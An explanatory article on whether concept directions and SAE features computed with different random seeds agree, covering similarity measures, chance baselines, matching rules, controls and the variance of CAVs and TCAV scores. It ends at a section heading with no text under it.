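# Do concept directions found with different random seeds agree, and does averaging them help?

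## What is a concept direction, and what changes when it is found again?

A concept direction is a vector that represents one human concept, such as truthfulness or the refusal of a request, inside a neural network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use these vectors to detect a concept by measuring how far the network's internal state extends along the vector, and to change the network's behavior by pushing the state along it. Most procedures for finding the vector from examples involve some chance, such as randomly sampling the examples, shuffling them, or starting the fit from random numbers. A second run with different random choices gives a second vector, which sometimes nearly coincides with the first and sometimes has little in common with it. The reasons for a disagreement matter as much as its size, because some causes go away with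 more data and others don't.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list using the surrounding tokens. The model then uses the last list to compute a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the list that a network computes at one layer for one input. An activation with $d$ numbers can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space, and $d$ often exceeds a thousand in current language models.

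The idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space goes back to word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers for single words. Take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if gender were a displacement that one could add to any word. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, carries the picture over to activations by splitting an activation $h$ into two parts:

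$$h = h_\perp + \alpha \hat f, \qquad \alpha = \hat f^\top h.$$

Here $\hat f$ is a concept direction of length 1, $\alpha$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and $h_\perp$ is the part of the activation at right angles to $\hat f$. One activation can extend along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture of the Matterhorn, which would score high on both "pyramid" and "peak".

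How far this picture holds is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. Known exceptions count against the strong version. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. This matters for repeated runs because the procedures below return a vector even if the network has no single direction for the concept.

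A concept direction also belongs to a particular place in the model. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026), a study of a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles, indexes each direction by the label it should capture, the token position, the component of the network and the method of construction. Two runs are repeats only if all four match. Researchers can then compare the directions of the two vectors, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

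### Four ways to compute one

The simplest method needs two groups of examples, one with the concept and one without. Average the activations in each group and subtract:

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

This is the difference of means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses it as a check on a trained classifier because it has no learned weights and no regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small). The difference of means also solves an optimisation problem when the examples come in pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that it is the vector $v$ that minimises the expected value of $\|h^+ - h^- - v\|^2$, so it is the single displacement that best fits all the pairs.

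A probe is a classifier that learns to recognise a concept from activations. A linear probe has one weight per dimension, and the usual recipe for it, logistic regression, turns an activation into a probability:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

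where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to its having it. The sum grows with confident mistakes, and the last term is a penalty on large weights. The weight vector $w$ is the concept direction. It stands at right angles to the flat boundary that divides the two groups.

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is similar to a concept direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* with examples from image recognition. To find a direction for "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, list options for the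 classifier, including logistic regression, support vector machines (which look for the boundary with the widest gap on either side) and the difference of means.

Probe weights and a difference of means can point in different directions even with unlimited data. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The concept adds 1 to the first, and an irrelevant, widely varying disturbance adds the same random amount to both. The disturbance averages out, so the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. A good classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the disturbance, so its weights point along $(1, -1)$, 45 degrees away. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes more generally that a probe can put weight on a dimension only to cancel noise. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a similar case in which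 a probe for truth tilts away from a second, overlapping feature, and they consider the difference of means a better estimate of the truth feature itself. The tilted vector is still the better detector on data of the same kind, so the choice depends on whether the goal is to recognise the concept or to learn what it adds to an activation.

A steering vector is any vector that one adds to activations to change what the model does, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$. Many steering vectors are differences of means put to this use. One can also search for a steering vector directly, by freezing the model $M$ and adjusting only $v$ until the model gives the outputs one wants:

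$$v^* = \arg\min_v \sum_i -\log p_M(a_i \mid h_i + v).$$

Here $a_i$ is the target text for example $i$, which Nwadike and colleagues set to the correct final answer. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in $v$, then adjusts $v$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends on $v$ only through its effect on the output, and the objective doesn't compare examples that have the concept with examples that lack it.

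With a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, nobody labels anything beforehand. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, lightly adapted, an encoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry and a decoder adds the entries up:

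$$z = \phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in some designs, a penalty $R$ on the strengths:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

The function $\phi$ applies the sparsity rule, which leaves most strengths at zero. The oldest designs use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and penalise the sum of the rest. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest values, for instance 64 out of 16,384, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each entry. Each entry is a feature, and its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, called the decoder vector, is its concept direction. Somebody names the concept only after looking at the inputs that activate the feature.

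### What can differ between two runs

All four methods depend on their examples. The difference of means, for instance, changes if the averages are taken over a different 200 sentences. A CAV uses both concept examples and random examples. The concept examples take a lot of effort to gather and usually stay the same from run to run, while the analyst redraws the random examples. Repeating a CAV this way therefore tests only how much it depends on the random examples.

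The order of the examples matters only for methods that learn from a few at a time. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each small batch, so early batches affect the weights that later ones start from. A mean is the same in any order. Starting weights matter only if the fitting begins from a guess. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also lists randomness within the learning algorithm, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

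Researchers usually control these choices with a seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, but "different seeds" can describe different experiments. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), three repeat runs each use one number both to split the data and to set the probe's starting weights, so differences between the runs mix two causes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give their SAEs the same data in the same order and change only the starting weights. The cleanest design varies the choices independently and tests every combination. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) does this with a set of seeds for starting weights and another for data order, which earlier work had controlled with a single number.

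Besides chance within one procedure, a change in the fitting procedure or the network can also change the direction. Switching the fitting method, or just changing the size of the penalty $\lambda$, poses a different fitting problem on the same data. Training a language model involves its own starting weights and data order, which *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) seeds separately. A retrained network has a new activation space, in which the old coordinates may mean nothing. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines a much smaller kind of change, how numerical precision and batch size can alter the activations of one unchanged network on the same text.

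With the network and the method held constant, the exposure looks like this:

| Method | New sample of examples | New order | New starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Moves the direction | No effect | There are none |
| Penalised logistic probe or CAV, run to convergence | Moves it | No effect | No effect |
| The same probe, stopped early | Moves it | Can move it | Can move it |
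| Steering vector from gradient descent | Moves it | Can move it | Can move it |
| SAE decoder vectors | Moves them | Can move them | Can move them |

### Losses with one lowest point and losses with many

The second and last rows of the table differ because of the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. On a convex loss, as in a bowl, going downhill leads to the lowest level from any starting point. If only one setting of the weights reaches that level, every run trained all the way to the minimum ends at that setting.

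The loss in penalised logistic regression has a single lowest point, so a fully converged fit can vary only with its data. Wenkmann and Garreau write the same problem as a maximisation and define their CAV as its "unique maximizer". When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly. Without the penalty, the loss then has no lowest point, because lengthening the weights always reduces it further. The direction still converges eventually to the separator with the widest margin, as Marks and Tegmark note, but real fits stop sooner. Each update is a weighted sum of training activations, so any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of those activations never changes, and it remains visible in the result when training stops early. Starting from zero avoids this.

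When gradient descent finds a steering vector $v$ through a frozen model, the loss isn't guaranteed to be bowl-shaped, because it depends on $v$ through all the non-linear layers above it.

SAE training is non-convex. Renumbering the features of a trained SAE doesn't change how well it works, but averaging the weights of the original and the renumbered copy blends unrelated features and makes the reconstruction much worse. If the loss were convex, the average of two equally good settings could never be worse than either one. Renumbering is harmless in itself because the features can be matched up again afterwards, but training with the same loss can also settle on solutions that differ in more than the numbering of their features.

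*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two true features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an SAE with two entries, of which only the stronger may be active. The ideal solution gives each feature its own entry and has zero loss. But suppose the first entry responds to both features and rebuilds each as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the second never activates. The loss is then 1. As long as the first entry responds to both features, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Training does not correct the second entry because it contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Two runs on the same data could end in these two states purely because they started from different weights.

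### Noise and ambiguity

Sampling noise is run-to-run variation that shrinks towards zero as the data grow. For a difference of means one can write it down. With $n$ independent examples in each group, the expected squared distance between the computed vector and the one that unlimited data would give is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-}{n},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-$ are the total variances of the activations within the two groups. Four times the data halves the typical error.

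A separate problem is non-identifiability, where the data and training objective don't fix a direction uniquely, even ignoring its length. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) defines a steering vector as identifiable if no other vector, except a rescaled copy, would produce the same outputs across all prompts and steering strengths. If other vectors would, testing more prompts cannot distinguish between them.

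If ten people measure the direction of a fixed arrow with a shaky instrument, their answers will scatter around the truth, and the average will usually be closer to it than a single reading. Suppose instead that each person is asked to hold up an arrow at right angles to a vertical pole. Any level arrow satisfies this, so one person may point north and another east, and both are right. A better instrument for finding the vertical would make the arrows more exactly level, but it wouldn't bring their compass bearings any closer together. The average of the ten is just another level arrow, no more correct than the others, and two arrows that point in opposite directions cancel out. All ten arrows do share the same level plane. The equivalent in activation space is a subspace, which is a plane through the origin or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and repeated runs can agree on a subspace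 while finding different directions within it.

The stuck SAE in the previous example fits neither description, because its objective has a better answer that the run failed to reach. If the data and their order stay fixed and only the starting weights change, any difference between runs cannot come from sampling noise. To tell a stuck run from a real tie between equally good answers, one also has to compare the final losses.

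When many boundaries separate the training examples perfectly, the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ determines which one is the unique optimum, and a different penalty could select another. Ten runs of a penalised probe on the same examples will agree exactly, but the direction they agree on depends partly on the penalty.

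## How is agreement between directions measured?

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, so only their directions count:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A cosine of 0.7 is weaker agreement than it may sound, since it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so at 0.7 about half is perpendicular to it. Matching at this level is also not transitive. A feature from one run can have cosine 0.7 with a feature from a second run, and that feature can have cosine 0.7 with one from a third, even when the first and third are perpendicular.

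### What chance alone produces

The chance level for the cosine between $u$ and $v$ comes from treating $v$ as a random direction. Rotating the coordinates so that $u$ lies along the first axis, and scaling $v$ to length 1, makes the cosine equal to the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and $v$ is equally likely to point any way, so each coordinate averages 0 and its square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 at $d = 768$ and 0.016 at $d = 4{,}096$. For large $d$ its distribution is close to a normal curve, as *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) shows for the angles. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) also derives the distribution of the smallest angle among many random vectors.

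*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to steering vectors that encourage a model to mention, in its written reasoning, a hint planted in the question. They built one vector for each of four kinds of hint. In the largest model they tested, three of the four vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions.

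The $1/\sqrt d$ formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. If two vectors are independent noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which lists the variances and covariances of the coordinates, their typical cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

The typical cosine expected by chance in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt d$ when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If 10 of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates have variance 1,000 and the rest have variance 1, it is about 0.22, which is about fourteen times $1/\sqrt d$.

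SAE comparisons need another correction, because they take the best match among thousands of candidates. The largest of $F$ draws from a normal curve lies about $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best of $F$ random candidates reaches a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this is 0.16. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives a closely related bound, $\sqrt{1-F^{-2/(d-1)}}$, which holds for any arrangement of the candidates and also comes to 0.16 here. The dictionary would need more than $10^{100}$ entries for a random direction to have a match at 0.7, the usual threshold for SAE features.

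An average of best matches is easier to misread, because chance alone can put it well above zero. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. The average best match between their unmodified SAEs was at most 0.32, when chance would give about 0.19. The chance level is higher in narrower networks. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports an average of 0.73 for a 128-dimensional network, which is only 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries.

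### Matching features between two dictionaries

Because the numbering of an SAE's features is arbitrary, one has to decide which feature in one dictionary corresponds to which in the other before comparing them. Nearest-neighbour matching takes each feature in the first dictionary and finds the one in the second with the highest cosine. Several features can end up with the same partner. Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, gives every feature its own partner and maximises the total similarity:

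$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{F}\cos\!\big(d_k,\,d'_{\pi(k)}\big),$$

where $d_k$ and $d'_k$ are the decoder vectors of the two dictionaries and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them off.

Suppose features $a$ and $b$ have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with $x$, and 0.6 and 0.1 with $y$. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both $a$ and $b$ with $x$, which gives two matches above 0.7. Hungarian matching picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Pairing $a$ with $x$ and $b$ with $y$ gives 1.0, while pairing $a$ with $y$ and $b$ with $x$ gives 1.4, so it picks the latter, and only the match between $b$ and $x$ is above 0.7.

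Such conflicts are rare. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and divided the number of features that matched under both by the number that matched under either, which gave 0.978. Paulo and Belrose likewise found the share of matched features "essentially unchanged" between the two rules. For most features in their SAEs, the Hungarian partner was the nearest neighbour. Nearest-neighbour matching also takes much less computation, so Gerasimov and colleagues could use it to estimate every feature's reappearance rate, which is the share of other runs in which the feature's best cosine is at least 0.7.

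### What counts as a match

The choice of which vectors to compare matters much more. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose compute one Hungarian matching from the encoder weights, which determine when each feature activates, and another from the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

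Jedryszek and Crook report both kinds of count for the same SAEs. In one set, trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter test. In their unmodified language-model SAEs, the figures were under 10% and under 2%. Percentages of "shared features" from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same test.

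The threshold of 0.7 has some empirical support. In Paulo and Belrose's plots the matched pairs form two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of poor matches. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they didn't. Other SAEs give less clear-cut results. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. These are their results for one type of SAE on the language model Qwen3-8B:

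| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder give same partner | Both cosines above 0.3 as well | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66% | 34% | 7% | 1% |
| 25 million | 81% | 66% | 36% | 9% |
| 50 million | 85% | 73% | 49% | 18% |

The same pair of SAEs can thus seem to share most of their features or hardly any. The examples in Ghosh and colleagues' paper favor a strict threshold. In a pair of features with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both responded to comparatives such as those before "than". These examples illustrate the problem, but with only one hand-picked pair from each range, they don't show where the threshold should be.

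The first column also calls for caution, because the SAEs probably started from the same weights. Two of the three example pairs have the same entry number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were random and independent. Traces of a common start would make both matchings more likely to pair an entry with the same partner.

Some studies avoid a threshold by averaging over all matched pairs, as in the score that *Position* (2025) recommends for comparing whole dictionaries. But an average of 0.58 could mean either that every feature has a mediocre match or that half match perfectly and the other half match only at the chance level of 0.16.

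### Overlap between subspaces

Two runs can fail every feature-by-feature test and still find the same subspace. Suppose one run's features are the four axes of a four-dimensional space, and another run's are

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Every cosine between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7. But any vector that can be built from the first run's four features can also be built from the second run's four.

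To measure this, let $P_A$ be the projector onto run A's subspace, the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. With run B's decoder vectors as the columns of $X_B$, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|P_A X_B\|_F^2}{\|X_B\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This is the share of run B's squared length that lies inside run A's subspace, and it equals 1 in the example.

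The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the subspace. An $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space contains on average $r/d$ of a random vector's squared length. When $d = 768$, this is 0.5% for a 4-dimensional subspace but 60% for a 460-dimensional one, so a high overlap between large subspaces may be largely due to chance. Gerasimov and colleagues keep only the $r$ directions that capture the most of one run's features, and vary $r$. They then compare how well these directions capture another run's features with how well that run's own best $r$ directions capture them.

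### When directions disagree but scores agree

So far the comparisons have involved only the vectors. A probe's output also depends on the activations that it reads. Its score for an activation $h$ is $w^\top h$, plus a constant that has no effect on correlations. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance between two probes' scores is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_1^\top(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top w_2\big]=w_1^\top\Sigma w_2.$$

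By the same formula, the variances of the scores are $w_1^\top\Sigma w_1$ and $w_2^\top\Sigma w_2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\operatorname{corr}=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma w_1\cdot w_2^\top\Sigma w_2}}.$$

The correlation is the cosine formula with each axis weighted by how much the activations vary along it. It equals the cosine when the activations vary equally in all directions.

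Two probes can point in roughly opposite directions and still rank most inputs similarly. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated axes with variances 100 and 1, and the probes have weight vectors $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. The dot product of these vectors is $1-9=-8$ and each has squared length 10, so their cosine is −0.8. But the covariance of the probes' scores is $100-9=91$ and each score has variance $100+9=109$, so the scores correlate at $91/109 = 0.83$. The correlation is high because the weights differ only on the second axis, along which the activations hardly vary.

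The reverse can also happen. The vectors $(3,10)$ and $(-3,10)$ have a cosine of 0.83, while their scores correlate at −0.8.

A correlation between scores holds only for the data used to compute it. If new inputs raised the variance of the second axis to 100, the correlation between the first pair of probes would fall from 0.83 to −0.8. The two vectors would also have different effects if used for steering, because they push activations in opposite directions along the second axis.

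SAE features can also match more closely in direction than in activity. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated artificial activations from 3,072 known features. One SAE recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.98, but its feature strengths correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Computing the best strengths separately for each input, while keeping the dictionary fixed, raised the correlation to 0.98, so most of the error came from the encoder. For SAEs trained on real activations, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that longer training increases agreement between decoder vectors, while agreement in activations and function lags behind.

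Nguyen and colleagues found that a steering vector built from one benchmark's questions also worked on other benchmarks, although it had low cosine similarity with the vectors built from those benchmarks. This is a weaker example because the vector came from an early layer, and low cosine similarity is less surprising between vectors from different layers.

### Controls

The formulas for chance levels assume random vectors, but trained dictionaries are not random and may, for example, contain tight clusters. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares its results with the agreement between two random dictionaries of the same size. A stricter control applies one random rotation to the whole of the real partner dictionary, which preserves every angle within it but destroys any correspondence with the other run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor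 Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found no match above 0.7 after such a rotation.

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations may both be skewed toward the directions with the most variance, which raises the cosines even between unrelated features. A random rotation removes this effect, but the control should perhaps keep it. Comparing each feature with random others from its own dictionary gives a chance level that includes the effect.

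For probes and differences of means, researchers can shuffle the concept labels separately for each run and compute the directions again. The activations keep their uneven variances but the labels no longer carry information, so the cosines between the new directions are those the method produces without a concept. Shuffling can also test claims about which features reappear. Lim and colleagues shuffled the labels "stable" and "unstable" 1,000 times, and their classifier dropped to chance.

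Neither control shows that the agreement reflects anything the network has learned. To test this, researchers can repeat the whole procedure, using the same text, on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Any agreement in this network must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE training. Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control and found far less agreement than in the trained network.

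The runs also need independent starting weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose decoder vectors must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs still compete with ordinary ones on standard metrics. If two of them began from the same values and then drifted independently to that limit, their decoder vectors would have cosines of about $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ even if they had learned nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier study that matched features across layers, because all its SAEs had the same starting seed.

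Even with all these controls, two runs could agree on the same wrong answer. Researchers can check for this directly with artificial data, where the true features are known. Across the methods and settings Choi and colleagues tested, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and at 0.99 with recovery of the true strengths. However, their artificial features had random, independent directions, and the features of a real network may not.

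## Do directions computed from labelled examples agree?

A difference of means converges as the data grow, because it is one average minus another. The weights of a fitted classifier have no such simple formula, so it is harder to work out whether they converge and how fast. Wenkmann and Garreau answer this for CAVs in the usual situation, where analysts have the same few dozen concept examples in every run and can draw as many random examples as they like.

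### How fast a CAV settles

Keep $n$ concept examples fixed, draw $N$ random ones, and let $\beta_N$ be the weight vector of the penalised logistic regression that separates them. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, as $N$ grows,

$$\sqrt N\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,V),$$

where $\beta_\infty$ is a fixed vector and $V$ a fixed covariance matrix. In other words, the error in the CAV, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, approaches a normal distribution whose spread doesn't depend on $N$. The variance of the vector, which they define as the sum of the variances of its coordinates, therefore falls as $1/N$ (given one more technical condition). Ten times as many random examples cut it to a tenth. They derive the same rate for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, and for the difference of means.

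The proof makes four assumptions. The random examples must surround the average concept example, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction. The classifier's constant term must fall at the right rate to offset the growing imbalance between the two groups. The random activations must not have heavy tails, which holds if they are bounded or normally distributed. $\beta_N$ must converge to a limit $\beta_\infty$.

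That last assumption matters most for the question of agreement. The theorem gives the speed at which CAVs approach a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit exists. The assumption is plausible for penalised logistic regression, since the loss has a single lowest point for every sample. It could fail for a method with many equally good solutions, and then the theorem wouldn't apply.

The proof also shows what the limit depends on. If $Z$ is a random example's activation, $\bar x$ the average concept activation and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, then

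$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[Z\,e^{\beta_\infty^\top Z}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta_\infty^\top Z}\big]}=\bar x-\frac{\lambda}{n}\,\beta_\infty .$$

The left side is an average of the random activations, weighted towards those further along $\beta_\infty$. The limit $\beta_\infty$ is the vector for which this average equals $\bar x$, apart from a correction for the penalty. So $\beta_\infty$ depends on the concept examples only through their number and their average.

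A new set of 50 concept photos would change $\bar x$ and therefore the limit, and no number of random photos would correct the shift. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this variation separately by redrawing concept sets of various sizes, and found that vectors from larger sets generally varied less.

### What the experiments found

They tested the prediction on four kinds of data:

- **Images:** ResNet-50 and other image networks, with concepts such as "striped" and "dotted".
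- **Tables:** a small network that predicts from census records whether a person earns over $50,000, with "male" and "female" as the concepts.
- **Text:** a classifier of film reviews based on the language model BERT, and a small language model called SmolLM2, with groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.
- **Images with text:** CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which process both, with the same visual concepts as before.

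At each value of $N$ from 10 to 300 they computed 50 CAVs from fresh draws, measured the variance, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They then fitted curves of the form $a/N+b$. If the theorem described this range exactly, $b$ would be zero. Here are the fits for one image layer and one text layer (the next subsection explains the score in the last column):

| Network and layer | Method | Variance of the vector | Variance of the TCAV score |
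|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Difference of means | 7.2/N + 0.01 | 0.043/N + 0.0003 |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Logistic regression | 7.7/N + 0.10 | 0.040/N + 0.0013 |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Hinge loss | 3.0/N + 0.49 | 0.017/N + 0.0031 |
| BERT, layer 4 | Difference of means | 3.3/N + 0.00 | 0.449/N + 0.0000 |
| BERT, layer 4 | Logistic regression | 4.3/N + 0.10 | 0.329/N + 0.0226 |
| BERT, layer 4 | Hinge loss | 3.0/N + 0.30 | 0.235/N + 0.0368 |

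The difference of means follows the $1/N$ law closely. The other two methods improve with $N$ but level off. For logistic regression on the image layer, the constant term makes up about four fifths of the fitted variance at $N=300$, so more random examples would help little if the curve continued. For vectors scaled to length 1, the average cosine between two runs is 1 minus the variance, so a constant of 0.49 would limit the average cosine to about 0.5, however large $N$ is.

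The constants may not be true lower limits. The theorem describes very large $N$, and Wenkmann and Garreau explain the slower cases by suggesting that 300 examples may be too few for it to apply. The hinge-loss fits also use stochastic gradient descent, which adds variation if it stops early, and that variation may not shrink as the sample grows.

Starting weights seem to contribute little to the variance. On the census data, Wenkmann and Garreau changed the seed for the starting weights and got nearly identical curves of variance against $N$. This shows only that the scatter across samples is about the same for each starting seed. A more direct test would fit the same sample from several starting points and compare the vectors.

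### Why a score can stay noisy after the vector settles

Analysts often compute a CAV in order to ask whether a concept influences a network's decisions, for example whether stripes make an image classifier more likely to answer "zebra". The usual method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced together with the CAV itself. For each zebra photo $x$, it computes the sensitivity

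$$S(x)=\nabla g(h(x))^\top v,$$

where $v$ is the CAV, $h(x)$ the photo's activation and $g$ the part of the network that turns an activation into a score for "zebra". The sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos with positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means that stripes push the network towards "zebra", and 0.5 means no consistent effect.

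Since $S(x)$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $v$, its variance also falls as $1/N$. But the TCAV score uses only the sign of $S(x)$, which even a tiny error can flip. Suppose the gradient is the same for every zebra photo, as it would be if all the layers above were linear. Every photo then has the same sensitivity, and if the true sensitivity is zero, the TCAV score will be 1 in about half the runs and 0 in the others, even with millions of random examples.

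Wenkmann and Garreau attribute most of the lasting noise in TCAV scores to borderline points, which are inputs with sensitivities at or near zero. When the true sensitivity is close to zero, the sign of its estimate eventually stops flipping, once the error in $S(x)$ is much smaller than $|S(x)|$, but when it is exactly zero, the sign keeps flipping indefinitely.

The paper's fits suggest that the vector also contributes to the noise. In the table, noise in the TCAV score levels off at a higher value for methods whose vectors also level off at a higher value. On the BERT layer, the constant for logistic regression corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15 in the score, enough to move it from 0.5 to 0.65. With the difference of means, on the same layer and concepts, the constant is nearly zero. If borderline points were the only cause, we would expect some noise to remain there too.

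Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the sign with a graded vote:

$$\text{α-TCAV}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Phi\big(\alpha\,S(x)\big).$$

Here $X$ is the set of zebra photos and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1, but one near zero now counts as about ½, whether it is positive or negative. $\alpha$ sets the steepness of the curve, and the formula approaches ordinary TCAV as $\alpha$ grows. At a fixed $\alpha$, a small error in $S(x)$ changes the value of $\Phi$ by at most about $0.4\,\alpha$ times that error, so the noise in the score shrinks along with the noise in the vector.

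Schnoor and colleagues derive two choices of $\alpha$, assuming normally distributed sensitivities. One uses a single CAV to get the same expected score as averaging TCAV scores over several runs, with no greater variance. The other turns each vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

A probability of this kind can't remove all the noise. As the data grow, it has to respond to smaller and smaller sensitivities, so $\alpha$ must grow too. For an input whose true sensitivity is exactly zero, the vote is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a coin flip, so the result of a single run for a neutral concept is less noisy but still random.

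### Steering vectors from resampled pairs

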